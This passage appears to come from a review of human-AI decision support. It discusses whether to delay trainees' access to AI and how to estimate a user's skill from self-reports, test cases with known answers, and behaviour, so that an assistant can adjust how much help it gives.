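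The never-skilling argument is the basis for delayed access, which would keep AI from trainees until they had learned the basics. But research on expertise reversal suggests that beginners need the most support, so withholding AI makes sense only if a teacher or a good textbook replaces it. A proper trial would give some trainees AI from the first day and others only after, say, six months, then test both groups without AI a year later.

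The rules should also distinguish the skill being taught from the other tasks in an assignment. For example, a pharmacy student can calculate doses by hand and still let AI format the report.

### Finding out how skilled the user is

A tool can adjust its help only if it can identify who needs it. Asking people is easy but unreliable. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) notes that studies of AI-assisted programming commonly measure expertise by self-reported experience, and that their findings conflict on whether experienced people gain more from AI.

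Self-ratings can still predict how people will react to a tool. Wolczynski suggests using a short questionnaire to decide who gets an AI that abstains. That could make confident users more receptive to advice, but it would treat an overconfident beginner and an expert alike. If the same questionnaire decided who could work without checks, the beginner's mistakes could go uncaught.

A better measure is a short test on cases with known answers, though the result is still uncertain. Someone who gets 16 of 20 cases right (80 per cent) could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. Skill also varies by topic, so a doctor may need separate tests for chest infections and rare blood diseases. Twenty cases on each of ten topics would mean 200 cases before the tool could adjust its help.

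Asking for the user's answer first can supply some of this evidence during ordinary work. If the hospital later learns the correct diagnoses, it can compare them with a doctor's first answers and build a record of the doctor's accuracy on each kind of case. If nobody confirms the diagnoses, the hospital can measure only how often the doctor agrees with the AI.

A user's behaviour gives quicker but more ambiguous clues to their skill. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) describes an AI tutor that increases or withdraws help according to what the learner does. A tutor could give a fuller hint after two failed attempts and a smaller one after a success, without labelling the learner a novice. Speed is harder to interpret, because a two-second answer may come from an expert who recognises the case or from someone guessing.

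Measuring each user's skill may not always be worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that tailoring their arrangement to people's effort, early accuracy and understanding of the instructions would hardly improve accuracy. All their participants were lay people, so the benefit could be larger in a hospital that employs both students and consultants. Job title and a short test might be enough to separate those two groups, but not to identify a consultant who is out of practice with a particular disease.
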